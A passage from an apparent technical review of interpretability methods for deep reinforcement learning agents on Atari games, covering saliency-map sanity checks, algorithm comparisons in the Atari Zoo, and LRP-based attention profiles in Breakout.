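They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. With object masking, the correlations between distance and saliency were between −0.063 and 0.039. With blurring, the correlation differed reliably from zero for only one enemy (−0.126), though there were fewer data for the other four. Moving an enemy closer therefore hardly changed its saliency, even where distance and saliency were correlated in ordinary play. This does not show that the agent fails to notice nearby enemies, because nobody measured whether it avoided them.

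Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring and cannot explain behaviour without further tests.

### Why a salient object may not drive the action

Several properties can share the same pixels. In Breakout, the tunnel occupies the same pixels as one end of the wall. In Amidar, the score rises with time, so it can also indicate how much time has passed. Neighbouring objects cause a similar problem, because a blur centred on the ball also covers the paddle when the two are close.

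Some saliency also comes from the picture itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied several saliency methods to a single convolutional layer with random weights, and the maps looked like the output of an edge detector. In an area of uniform colour, the same units are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also give black pixels a score of zero whatever the network has learned, and many Atari backgrounds are black.

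An object's total saliency score depends on how many pixels it has as well as on each pixel's score. A wall of 1,000 pixels scoring 0.01 each totals 10, while a ball of 10 pixels scoring 0.5 each totals 5.

The altered images can also mislead the network. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents to move a simulated robot arm to a target and found that some agents mistook the blurred patch for the target. The researchers replaced the blur with a patch from the average of many frames, which roughly shows what usually appears there.

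Even an accurate saliency map may explain the wrong output. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) uses a method that divides an output among the input features according to their average effect. The paper notes that applying this method to a value function explains the function's predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) therefore treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as three separate things to explain.

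### Randomising the weights

Huber and colleagues ran a sanity check on DQN agents that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels.

Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomised, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. In maps that multiply the input by the gradient, the signs of the scores were scrambled, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same for layer-wise relevance propagation, with the bird still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

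Most of the five perturbation methods passed on the DQN agents. The Greydanus method depended only weakly on the output layer, which Huber and colleagues traced to the method's formula. Replacing the blur with black patches made little difference, but scoring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the change across all actions, made the maps depend much more strongly on the learned weights. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also separates the actions, by training a second network to produce one map for each.

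*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that two kinds of gradient map for VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a real tree and a "villager-tree", a villager standing under leaves where the trunk should be. The maps showed slightly more saliency on the real tree, but in one recorded run the agent attacked the villager. So although failing the tests makes a method unsuitable for studying what an agent has learned, a method that passes may still point to the wrong object.

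### Benchmarks of faithfulness

A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it marks as important are the ones that affect the network's output. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly measure this by removing the features the map marks as critical and seeing how far the agent's performance falls.

Huber and colleagues did the reverse on their DQN agents. They started from a fully obscured screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, in order of saliency. The sooner the output for the agent's original action recovers, the higher the map scores. These are the average scores for the action's predicted value and for its advantage, over 1,000 screens per game, when the obscured screen was black:

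| Game and output | Black patches | Greydanus method | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
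| Space Invaders, value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Of these methods, black patches did best for value, and SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action, did best for advantage. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected marked the game score as relevant, while the other methods' maps regularly did. A researcher could therefore report that a DQN agent "attends to the score" or that it doesn't, depending on the method, and the two maps would reflect different parts of the same output.

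The ranking also depends on how the benchmark hides the pixels. When Huber and colleagues used random noise instead of black, random maps beat every method on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Retuning two of the methods raised their scores with noise but lowered their scores on black screens to about the level of random maps. Scores also varied widely between screens, with a spread often larger than the average. A screen that is almost entirely black or noisy is at least as unfamiliar to the agent as one with a blurred patch.

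*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids unfamiliar inputs by training Connect Four agents on boards where the colours of some pieces are hidden. Each saliency method then chooses which colours an agent may see, and the agents play each other. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that did well at finding the pieces known to matter, although it fails the randomisation check on image classifiers, so the two kinds of test can disagree. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard set of tests that includes DQN agents for Breakout and Pong. It also measures whether an explanation stays largely the same when the input changes slightly.

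### Controlled comparisons and their limits

Beylier and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that careful comparisons can avoid these problems. They compute maps on the same 50 labelled screens for every agent at every stage of training. This keeps the size, colour and edges of each object constant, so any difference between two maps must come from the networks' weights. They also repeat their main results with other saliency methods and pair the maps with tests of behaviour, such as recolouring the bricks in Breakout.

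This answers the edge-detector objection well, but less so when a method treats two algorithms differently. The Greydanus formula, for example, counts shifts common to all the outputs, which reflect predicted reward in DQN but not in a PPO actor. Replication across methods helps most when the methods are unlike each other. In networks with a common type of unit and no bias terms, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient, so its agreement with a gradient map is weaker evidence than its agreement with a blurring map.

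Dai and colleagues compared saliency maps with behaviour by placing a red cube beside the red ball that their robot arms had to reach. For one arm, the maps showed a lot of saliency on the cube in one group of agents and very little in another. Yet the success rate fell about equally, from 99.5% to 27.4% in the first group and to 25.8% in the second. The maps came from the best agent in each group and the success rates from all of them, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the maps did not show that the second group was just as easily distracted.

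Interventions can be ambiguous too. When Dai and colleagues made the robot arm invisible, nearly all their agents failed almost completely. The agents may have needed to see the arm, or the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted their behaviour. One group, which had trained with randomised colours and also received the arm's joint positions as numbers, still succeeded 91.6% of the time, down from 99.1%. That result is much easier to interpret, because agents that reach the target without seeing the arm cannot depend heavily on seeing it.

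## Seven algorithms compared on the same Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues studied A3C agents and Atrey and colleagues studied A2C agents, so neither group could tell whether agents trained with another algorithm would rely on different features. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, had also studied a single algorithm, DQN. The first broad comparison was the Atari Zoo, a collection of trained agents for 55 games that Such and colleagues put online in 2018 and published in 2019.

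The Zoo covers policy-gradient, value-based and evolutionary algorithms. The evolutionary ones don't use gradients computed through the network. A genetic algorithm copies the best-scoring networks in a population and makes random changes to their weights. Evolution strategies try many random changes to one network and move its weights towards the changes that scored well. With both methods, the network outputs actions directly and isn't trained to predict reward.

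| Algorithm | Family | Where the agents came from | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Policy-gradient | New training runs | 20 parallel games |
| IMPALA | Policy-gradient | New training runs | 25 parallel games |
| Ape-X | Value-based | New training runs | 384 parallel games, buffer of 2.1 million steps |
| DQN | Value-based | Imported | Set by the earlier release |
| Rainbow | Value-based | Imported | Set by the earlier release |
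| Evolution strategies | Evolutionary | New training runs | Population of 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | Evolutionary | New training runs | Population of 1,000 |

Such and colleagues ran each of the five newly trained algorithms at least three times per game. All seven algorithms use the same standard input and convolutional layers, but their later layers differ somewhat. A2C and IMPALA have a critic, Ape-X has two fully connected streams, and Rainbow predicts a distribution of returns for each action.

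For the new runs, the Zoo includes copies of each agent from several points in training, so researchers can compare agents after the same number of frames or at about the same score. The DQN and Rainbow agents came from Dopamine, an earlier release by Google researchers that supplied only the final networks, so they can't be compared with A2C agents of equal skill unless their final scores happen to match. Ape-X is the only value-based algorithm with intermediate copies, and it differs from A2C in much more than its loss.

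### Filters that favour the newest frame

The filters in the first convolutional layer connect directly to the pixels, so their weights are easier to interpret than those of later layers. In agents trained with gradient-based methods, these filters sometimes looked like edge detectors, though less crisp than those in networks trained on photographs. When DQN and A2C failed to learn, as they often did in Venture, their filters looked more random. Filters in evolved agents were irregular even when the agents scored well.

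Each filter has separate weights for the four frames in the stack. Such and colleagues averaged the absolute size of these weights for each frame and compared the older frames with the newest. In DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C, the newest frame had the largest weights. The evolved networks did not have this pattern. Weights shrinking during training doesn't seem to explain it, because the evolution strategies also used a penalty on large weights and didn't produce it.

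The difference here is between agents trained with gradients and agents trained by evolution. DQN and A2C both use gradients, so this result is no evidence that value-based and policy-gradient agents use information about time differently.

Large weights on a frame are only indirect evidence that an agent relies on it. A filter can detect motion with a modest weight on an older frame, and a stationary wall appears in all four frames. Earlier work does give the measure some support. Such and colleagues ranked games by how much weight DQN put on past frames, and three of their top four were among eight games that earlier researchers, using a different method, had identified as ones where DQN uses its memory of those frames. A direct test would replace the older frames with copies of the newest one and measure the drop in score.

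### Noise on the screen

Such and colleagues next added increasing amounts of random noise to the observations in 13 games and recorded how far the scores fell. A2C, IMPALA and the evolutionary algorithms, which all represent the policy directly, lost a smaller share of their noise-free scores than the value-based algorithms did.

But the value-based agents had higher scores to begin with, which Such and colleagues give as a confounding factor. If noise cuts one agent's score from 10,000 to 6,000 and another's from 1,000 to 800, the first has lost 40% and the second 20%, yet the first still plays far better. The first may also have lost a difficult skill that the second never had. Such and colleagues planned to repeat the test with agents that had all reached human level. When comparing scores with each algorithm's own best, they left out three of the 13 games because at least one algorithm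 played those games worse than random even without noise.

The grouping doesn't isolate the effect of the policy-gradient loss either. Evolutionary algorithms have no such loss, and A2C and IMPALA train their encoders partly on value errors. In a separate test that added noise to the convolutional weights, the two policy-gradient algorithms were the most robust, although Such and colleagues saw no conclusive trend. They had expected the evolutionary agents to do well because those agents had trained under random changes to their weights.

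An algorithm's family is a poor guide to its robustness, because later experiments found differences within each family. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024), pretrained A2C agents generally withstood adversarial changes, which are small alterations to the Atari screen chosen to mislead the network, better than PPO agents did, except on Pong. In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021), QR-DQN sometimes learned well under noise that made DQN's training diverge.

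### Recognising an algorithm by its screens

Agents trained by different algorithms also end up in different parts of a game. For each of the 13 games, Such and colleagues trained a small image classifier to name the algorithm from a single greyscale frame of an agent's play. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of an algorithm's frames that the classifier identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among seven equally common algorithms would score about 0.14. The average score was 0.91 across all 13 games. It was lowest in Atlantis, at 0.73, and reached 0.96 in five games, including Amidar and Venture.

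These figures probably overstate how distinctive the algorithms are. The test set was 20% of the frames, and Such and colleagues don't describe keeping whole runs out of training. If frames from the same run were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have learned to recognise individual agents. There were three runs of each algorithm, so it would have been better to train the classifier on two and test it on the third. The classifier could also have used the score display, since stronger algorithms reach higher scores.

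In Seaquest, the classifier most often confused A2C, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm with one another, because videos show that their agents played alike. In all three runs of each algorithm, the submarine dived to the bottom and shot fish until its oxygen ran out. The value-based agents played in a more sophisticated way. Such and colleagues suggest that greedily searching for a better policy often gets stuck in habits like this, and that learning action values can avoid them.

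### What agents see and what their networks extract

The classifier shows that agents visit different screens, but it can't show that their networks extract different features from the same screen, because it uses no data from inside the networks.

In plots of agents' internal vectors, it is easy to confuse differences in how the encoders process screens with differences in which screens the agents reach. In Such and colleagues' plot for an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest, one cluster of vectors came from the agent surfacing to refill its oxygen. An A2C agent that never surfaces can't have that cluster in a plot of its own play, even if its encoder would handle those screens the same way. To compare the encoders, a researcher has to give both networks the same screens, as Beylier and colleagues later did with their saliency maps.

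Even that doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since an encoder that never trained on surfacing screens may respond poorly to them. The algorithm would then have shaped the encoder through the experience it collected, not through its loss. Training two networks with different losses on the same recorded play would separate these effects, but the Zoo doesn't include such an experiment.

The Zoo includes some observations of single neurons. While watching a video of an Ape-X agent's activations in Seaquest, Such and colleagues noticed that the brightest neuron in the third convolutional layer followed the player's submarine. When they searched the agent's frames for the patches that activated this neuron most, they found patches containing submarines. In a Rainbow agent, a first-layer filter responded to blinking objects, which matters because the oxygen meter blinks when it runs low.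 They found no similarly specialised neuron in the evolved agents, whose activity seemed more spread out.

The submarine neuron is one neuron in one agent, and nobody switched it off to see whether play got worse. That test matters because an agent can encode information without using it sensibly, as Zahavy and colleagues found with DQN. In Seaquest, the activations in their agent's last hidden layer separated screens with a collected diver from screens without one, but the agent's predicted value didn't rise when it had a diver, and it sometimes shot at divers.

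Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched off neurons in PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Some of these agents played Pong with only 5 to 11 of the 64 neurons in the next layer active, and switching those off cut the score to −21, the worst possible. In ordinary PPO agents all 64 were active, so the same test switched off the whole layer and could not isolate the effect of any particular neuron.

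### How much runs of one algorithm differ

A difference between algorithms is meaningful only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same algorithm. In 2025, two researchers measured the variation between runs by training five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, with the same settings but different random seeds.

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the five agents scored between 21.27 and 22.03. In Breakout they scored between 41.2 and 343.6, and in Kung-Fu Master between 3,600 and 37,453. The researchers also took 5,000 frames from each agent, sorted them into groups of similar screens, and compared how much time each pair of agents spent in each group. The table gives the distance between each pair when the frames were sorted into 50 groups. A distance of 0 means the two agents divided their time between the groups identically, and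 1 means they had no group in common.

| Game | Closest pair | Most distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Enduro | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Pong | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Alien | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Q*bert | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Boxing | 0.15 | 0.99 |

The distances reflect more than skill. Three Q*bert agents, all trained with PPO, tied for the best score. Two of them visited almost the same screens, at a distance of 0.03, but the third was about 0.74 from both, so a frame classifier would easily tell it from the other two.

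The researchers then fed each agent's screens to the other agents' networks. In Freeway and Enduro, the actors and critics largely agreed. In Boxing and Q*bert they disagreed strongly, but each network was processing screens unlike those it had trained on, so the result again doesn't separate what the agents saw from what they learned to extract.

Five Q*bert agents that began with identical weights still had scores ranging from 800 to 4,050, so different starting weights were not the main cause of the differences between agents. Chance events in early play lead agents to different screens, and what each agent learns from those screens leads it back to similar ones.

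The five PPO agents may have agreed on Freeway because none of them used the image much, rather than because PPO reliably learns the same thing there. Norton reports that pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65% of the best possible score, or roughly 21 to 22 points, which is what the five agents scored.

Agents that play similarly can also differ internally. Norton trained three ordinary PPO agents on Pong with the same settings and measured how many directions their internal vectors effectively varied in. Two agents scored 20.5 and 20.6 and had about 13 and 11 effective directions. The third scored 14.4 and had 29. Norton measured each agent on screens from its own play, so some of the gap may come from differences in the screens.

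Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, work out how such splits can arise in a very simple task. A policy chooses between two branches, and the network has to store three features in only two dimensions. Which features end up overlapping depends on the branch the policy settles on, and that depends on which side of a tipping point it starts. If a run starts below the tipping point with probability $q$, two independent runs end up with the same arrangement with probability

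$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This is 0.82 when $q = 0.9$ and 0.5 when $q = 0.5$. The calculation assumes the network always fits its current data perfectly. PPO agents in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also developed different overlaps when they initially favoured different actions. Shi and colleagues suggest that replaying past experience could make runs agree more often, but they haven't tested this beyond the simple task. If they are right, DQN's replay buffer could make its runs more alike than PPO's for reasons unrelated to its loss.

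A single agent's results vary too. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents with each of three policy-gradient algorithms on five games and had every agent play 100 episodes. The A2C agents averaged about 2,425 in Q*bert but rarely scored near that, because individual agents' scores clustered around two separate values. Agents trained by the other two algorithms didn't show this pattern. A short recording of one agent can therefore miss one of its typical scores.

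With only three runs per algorithm, the minimum in the Zoo, two algorithms can easily appear to differ by chance. If they are equivalent on some measure, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six ranked agents into two groups of three. In two of these, every agent from one algorithm ranks above every agent from the other, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time in any one game. A pattern that repeats across many games, like the preference for the newest frame, is much less likely to be due to chance. With ten agents per algorithm, the number Beylier and colleagues later used to compare attention, the probability of a perfect separation by chance falls to about 1 in 92,000.

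### Adding curiosity to the comparison

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared DQN and PPO with three agents that also receive rewards for curiosity. One of them, ICM, gets a bonus when its model of the game predicts the next state badly. The other two use RND, which gives a bonus for screens where a trained network fails to match the output of a fixed random network. One of these two also has a transformer in its network. All five agents trained for a million steps on ten levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels.

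Pandev concludes that curiosity gives agents broader and more changeable attention and better representations. Gradient-based saliency maps covered 37.6% of the image for ICM, 31.5% for PPO and 28.1% for DQN. Pandev calls the trends reproducible but reports no repeated runs or margins of error. Given the variation among PPO agents described above, the gap of six percentage points between ICM and PPO is weak evidence for a difference between the algorithms, even for this one game.

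The DQN results are even harder to interpret because the agent's reward stayed low and flat throughout training. Its maps may be what any algorithm would produce before the agent has learned to play. Pandev also describes DQN's attention as narrow and static in one place but broad and diffuse in another, which would support opposite conclusions about value-based learning.

The claim about representations has a more basic problem, which is that the vectors used to test it did not come from the agents' own encoders. Pandev trained a separate image-compression network on the frames each agent had collected, then scored how neatly that network's vectors formed clusters. ICM scored 0.46 and DQN 0.28, where higher means better-separated clusters. An agent with a random encoder could score well if it happened to visit varied, easily grouped screens, so the scores reflect which parts of the game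 the agents visited rather than what their networks learned to extract from it.

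## Attention to the bricks in Breakout under four algorithms

The Atari Zoo showed that agents trained by different algorithms visit different screens, but it couldn't show whether their networks extract different features from the same screen. Beylier and colleagues tested this by giving every agent the same labelled screens. Their study appeared in November 2025, and they published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

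Ten agents were trained for each combination of algorithm (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) and game (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man). Every network had the same three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units, and only the output layers differed. DQN and QR-DQN had value outputs, while A2C and PPO had an actor and a critic that shared all the earlier layers.

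Beylier and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find out how much each object on the screen contributed to a network's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had already applied LRP to DQN agents playing Breakout. Their paper is the source of the standard example of a shortcut, an image classifier that responded to a printed label in horse photographs. When they pasted the label onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

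### Tracing an output back to the pixels

LRP starts with a number that the network has produced, such as a predicted value of 10 for "left". It divides that number among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's portion among the units below that, and continues down to the pixels. A unit's portion is called its relevance. Nothing is lost on the way down, so the relevances $R_p$ of all the pixels add up to the output $f(x)$:

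$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to it. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and its connection to unit $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $x_i w_{ij}$. The version of LRP used for these agents counts only positive contributions. It sets negative ones to zero, which gives $u_{ij}$, and then divides unit $j$'s relevance among all the units $k$ that feed it:

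$$u_{ij} = \max(0,\ x_i w_{ij}), \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_k u_{kj}}$$

In an invented example, a network's input represents the ball, the paddle and the bricks as one pixel each, all with a value of 1. Two hidden units, A and B, receive these pixels and feed the output for "left".

| | Weight from ball | Weight from paddle | Weight from bricks | Activation | Weight to "left" | Relevance |
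|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |

The output is 6 + 4 = 10. Unit A passes 4.5 of its 6 points to the ball and 1.5 to the paddle. It passes none to the bricks because their contribution to A is negative. Unit B passes 0.8 to the ball and 3.2 to the bricks. In total, the ball has a relevance of 5.3, the bricks 3.2 and the paddle 1.5, which add up to the output of 10.

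The relevance LRP assigns to an input can differ from the effect of removing that input. LRP assigned the bricks 3.2 points, but if they went black, A's activation would rise to 4, B's would fall to 1, and the output would fall by 1.2 points to 8.8. A gradient map would give the bricks 1.2 here, because it measures how the output changes when a pixel changes.

The rule that counts positive contributions gives black pixels no relevance. For the first layer, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule, which divides relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values.

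### From pixel scores to an attention profile

Beylier and colleagues ran LRP in two passes. The first goes from the output to the 512 units and keeps the most relevant ones, enough to account for at least 90% of the total. The second makes a separate pixel map for each unit it kept. For each object $o$, they added up the map over the object's pixels $P_o$, multiplied the sum by the unit's relevance, added the results for all the units in the selected set $S$, and averaged over the screens $X$:

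$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

In the invented network, unit A accounts for only 60% of the relevance, so the method keeps both units. If each unit's map adds up to 1, the bricks score 6 × 0 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, or 32% of the attention. The full set of shares is the agent's attention profile. For Breakout, it covers the ball, paddle, bricks and displayed score, and excludes any relevance on the background.

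The 50 screens for each game came from the play of ten trained and ten untrained A2C agents. Every screen showed all the objects, with none overlapping. Using these screens might favour A2C, since the other agents had to process screens from A2C's play rather than their own. Beylier and colleagues therefore repeated the Breakout analysis with new screens from each agent's own play. The shares for DQN and QR-DQN changed at some points during training, but their final profiles still showed the same dependence on the bricks.

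Because the profile adds up relevance over pixels, large objects have an advantage. Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected for size by dividing an object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen's area:

$$r(o) = \frac{R_o / R_{screen}}{A_o / A_{screen}}$$

Here $R_o$ and $A_o$ are the object's relevance and area, and $R_{screen}$ and $A_{screen}$ are the totals for the whole screen.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the wall has 400 times as many pixels as the ball, and the profile gives 60% of the relevance to the wall and 20% to the ball. Each ball pixel then has about 133 times the relevance of a brick pixel, so a share of 60% doesn't mean the bricks matter three times as much as the ball. Comparing the bricks' share between algorithms is safer, because every agent saw the same wall.

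### What the agents attended to in Breakout

Early in training, the four algorithms produced similar profiles. Before scores had improved noticeably, the shares of the bricks and the score display fell, while those of the ball and paddle rose. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found a similar order in six DQN training runs, each with 200 saved checkpoints. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle a few checkpoints later, and on the tunnels at the sides of the wall after about 40 checkpoints. They suggest that the ball comes first because its position and direction directly predict a point or a lost life, while the paddle affects the score only indirectly.

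Later, the bricks' share of attention climbed back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO agents. DQN was the only algorithm in which the share also rose early, when its score levelled off.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks without retraining the agents and measured the relative change in reward, where 0 means no change and −1 means that the agent lost all its reward. The table gives approximate results and some of the training settings.

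| | A2C | PPO | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 400 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Bricks' share of attention | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Change in reward with recoloured bricks | near 0 | near 0 | near −1 | near −1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight on the critic's error | 0.25 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Replay buffer (steps) | – | – | 100,000 | 100,000 |

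As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms, so DQN and QR-DQN agents don't fail whenever a large area of the screen looks unfamiliar. The new colour can't have hidden the ball either, because A2C and PPO agents played on the same recoloured screens without trouble.

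The result fits the bricks-left example, in which the number of bricks mattered for predicting value but not for choosing the move. Recolouring could then disturb the predicted values enough to change which action ranks first. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how close DQN's action values are to each other:

$$\Delta q = \frac{q_{max} - q_{min}}{q_{max}}$$

In a fully trained agent this gap was close to zero on most Breakout frames, so a small disturbance could change the action. This usually did no harm because the ball was far away. The gap widened when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to respond. To make the agent miss, the new colour must shift some action values relative to others by more than this wider gap. Recording the action values on recoloured screens would show whether it does.

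The A2C and PPO results apply to one kind of change in one game. In *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, PPO's scores dropped on every variation tested. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extends such tests to several kinds of agent, and its modifications include colour changes.

### Do the profiles separate by algorithm or by family?

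For each of the four games, Beylier and colleagues measured the distance between the final profiles of every pair of agents. Forty agents make 780 pairs. The test they used, called analysis of similarities, ranks these pairs from most to least alike and compares the average rank of pairs trained by different algorithms with that of pairs trained by the same one:

$$R = \frac{\bar{r}_{between} - \bar{r}_{within}}{780/2}$$

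$R$ is about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference and 1 if every same-algorithm pair is more alike than every mixed pair. It was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

The p-value was 0.01 in every game. To calculate it, Beylier and colleagues shuffled the algorithm labels 99 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an $R$ at least as large as the real one. The real arrangement also counts as one of the 100, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/100. This means that no shuffle reached the real $R$ in any game, and more shuffles would probably have given much smaller p-values. Because all four p-values are at the minimum, they can't show whether the evidence is stronger in some games than in others, and $R$ is the better guide to how cleanly the profiles separate.

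These values of $R$ are too high for a simple split between value-based and policy-gradient agents. If A2C and PPO had indistinguishable profiles, DQN and QR-DQN did too, and the two families were completely separate, $R$ would be 0.67. Of the 780 pairs, the 180 that share an algorithm and the 200 that share only a family would have the same average rank, 190.5, while the 400 from different families would average 580.5. $R$ was higher than 0.67 in all four games, so at least some algorithms within the same family also had different profiles. The high values show that an agent's algorithm and settings consistently affect its profile, but they are not evidence that the two families differ in the same way in every game. Evidence for a family difference comes mainly from the bricks in Breakout.

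### Agreement between saliency methods

LRP maps may be unreliable. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested many methods that send modified relevance scores backwards through a network, including LRP, and found that for all but one, the maps did not depend on the weights of later layers. This is partly because the rule that counts only positive contributions takes a weighted average with no negative terms at each step, and after enough averaging, maps that started from different units look alike.

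For Atari agents, the objection applies most strongly to claims about the output layer. If LRP is barely sensitive to how the last layers use the 512 units, a large brick share shows that the earlier layers respond to bricks, but it is weaker evidence that the choice of action depends on them. Differences between the algorithms' encoders can still appear in the maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends this version of LRP, arguing that the maps can reliably indicate which parts of the input would affect the output if covered, even though the maps hardly change when the weights are randomised.

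Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout and Space Invaders analyses on five agents per algorithm, using three other methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the screen) and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Profiles still differed substantially between algorithms, and DQN and QR-DQN still strongly preferred the bricks under all three methods. The blurring result is the strongest additional evidence because that method is the least like LRP.

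The bricks' share of the saliency depended on the method used to measure it. SmoothGrad gave them a larger share in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that its noise spreads saliency from the ball or the score display into the brick area, and that averaging then amplifies it. The methods also differ in how much saliency they place on objects. On the researchers' own versions of Pong, the three alternatives to LRP put more than 60% of it on the background, so a profile made with them describes less than half of the map. The 60% and 20% figures for the bricks are therefore specific to LRP, while the ranking of the algorithms is more reliable.

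The three alternatives also start from the 512-unit layer instead of the output, so they show which parts of the input affect the encoder's features. In A2C and PPO, the actor and critic share that layer. Information about the bricks should help the critic estimate value, but gradients and blurring still showed less emphasis on them in A2C and PPO than in DQN.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found less agreement between methods. LRP assigned strong relevance to the tunnel, but gradient maps of the same DQN agents did not highlight it at all, and they highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. Part of the tunnel's relevance under LRP may come from the neighbouring bricks. The first layer's filters are eight pixels wide and a brick is only about four pixels wide after the image is shrunk, so a filter that covers a one-brick gap also covers some of the wall. The squared-weight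 rule shares relevance among all the pixels under the filter.

### Differences in score and settings

Beylier and colleagues write that profiles differed between algorithms even at matched performance, but in Breakout, DQN scored only about half as much as the other algorithms. The gap matters because agents with different scores have seen different screens. According to Nikulin and colleagues, a full wall is worth 432 points and the player can clear only two walls, for a maximum of 864. An average of 400 is therefore close to one cleared wall, while an agent averaging 200 has seen much less of the late stages.

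The results for QR-DQN largely answer this objection. It scored about the same as A2C and PPO, but its brick share was about the same as DQN's, and recolouring the bricks ruined its play too. An agent can therefore rely strongly on the bricks without having a low score. The early rise in DQN's brick share is harder to interpret, because no other algorithm had that rise or the early plateau in score.

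The training settings differed as well, and Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its settings. A setting can explain the Breakout result only if it separates A2C and PPO from DQN and QR-DQN. This rules out the discount factor, which differed only for PPO, at 0.98. The learning rate remains a possible explanation, since both policy-gradient algorithms had higher rates than both value-based ones. The rates are hard to compare directly because the losses have different scales, but nobody has ruled out this explanation by training all four algorithms at several rates. A2C and PPO also gathered experience from 100 parallel copies of the game, which gave them a steady supply of varied, recent screens without a replay buffer.

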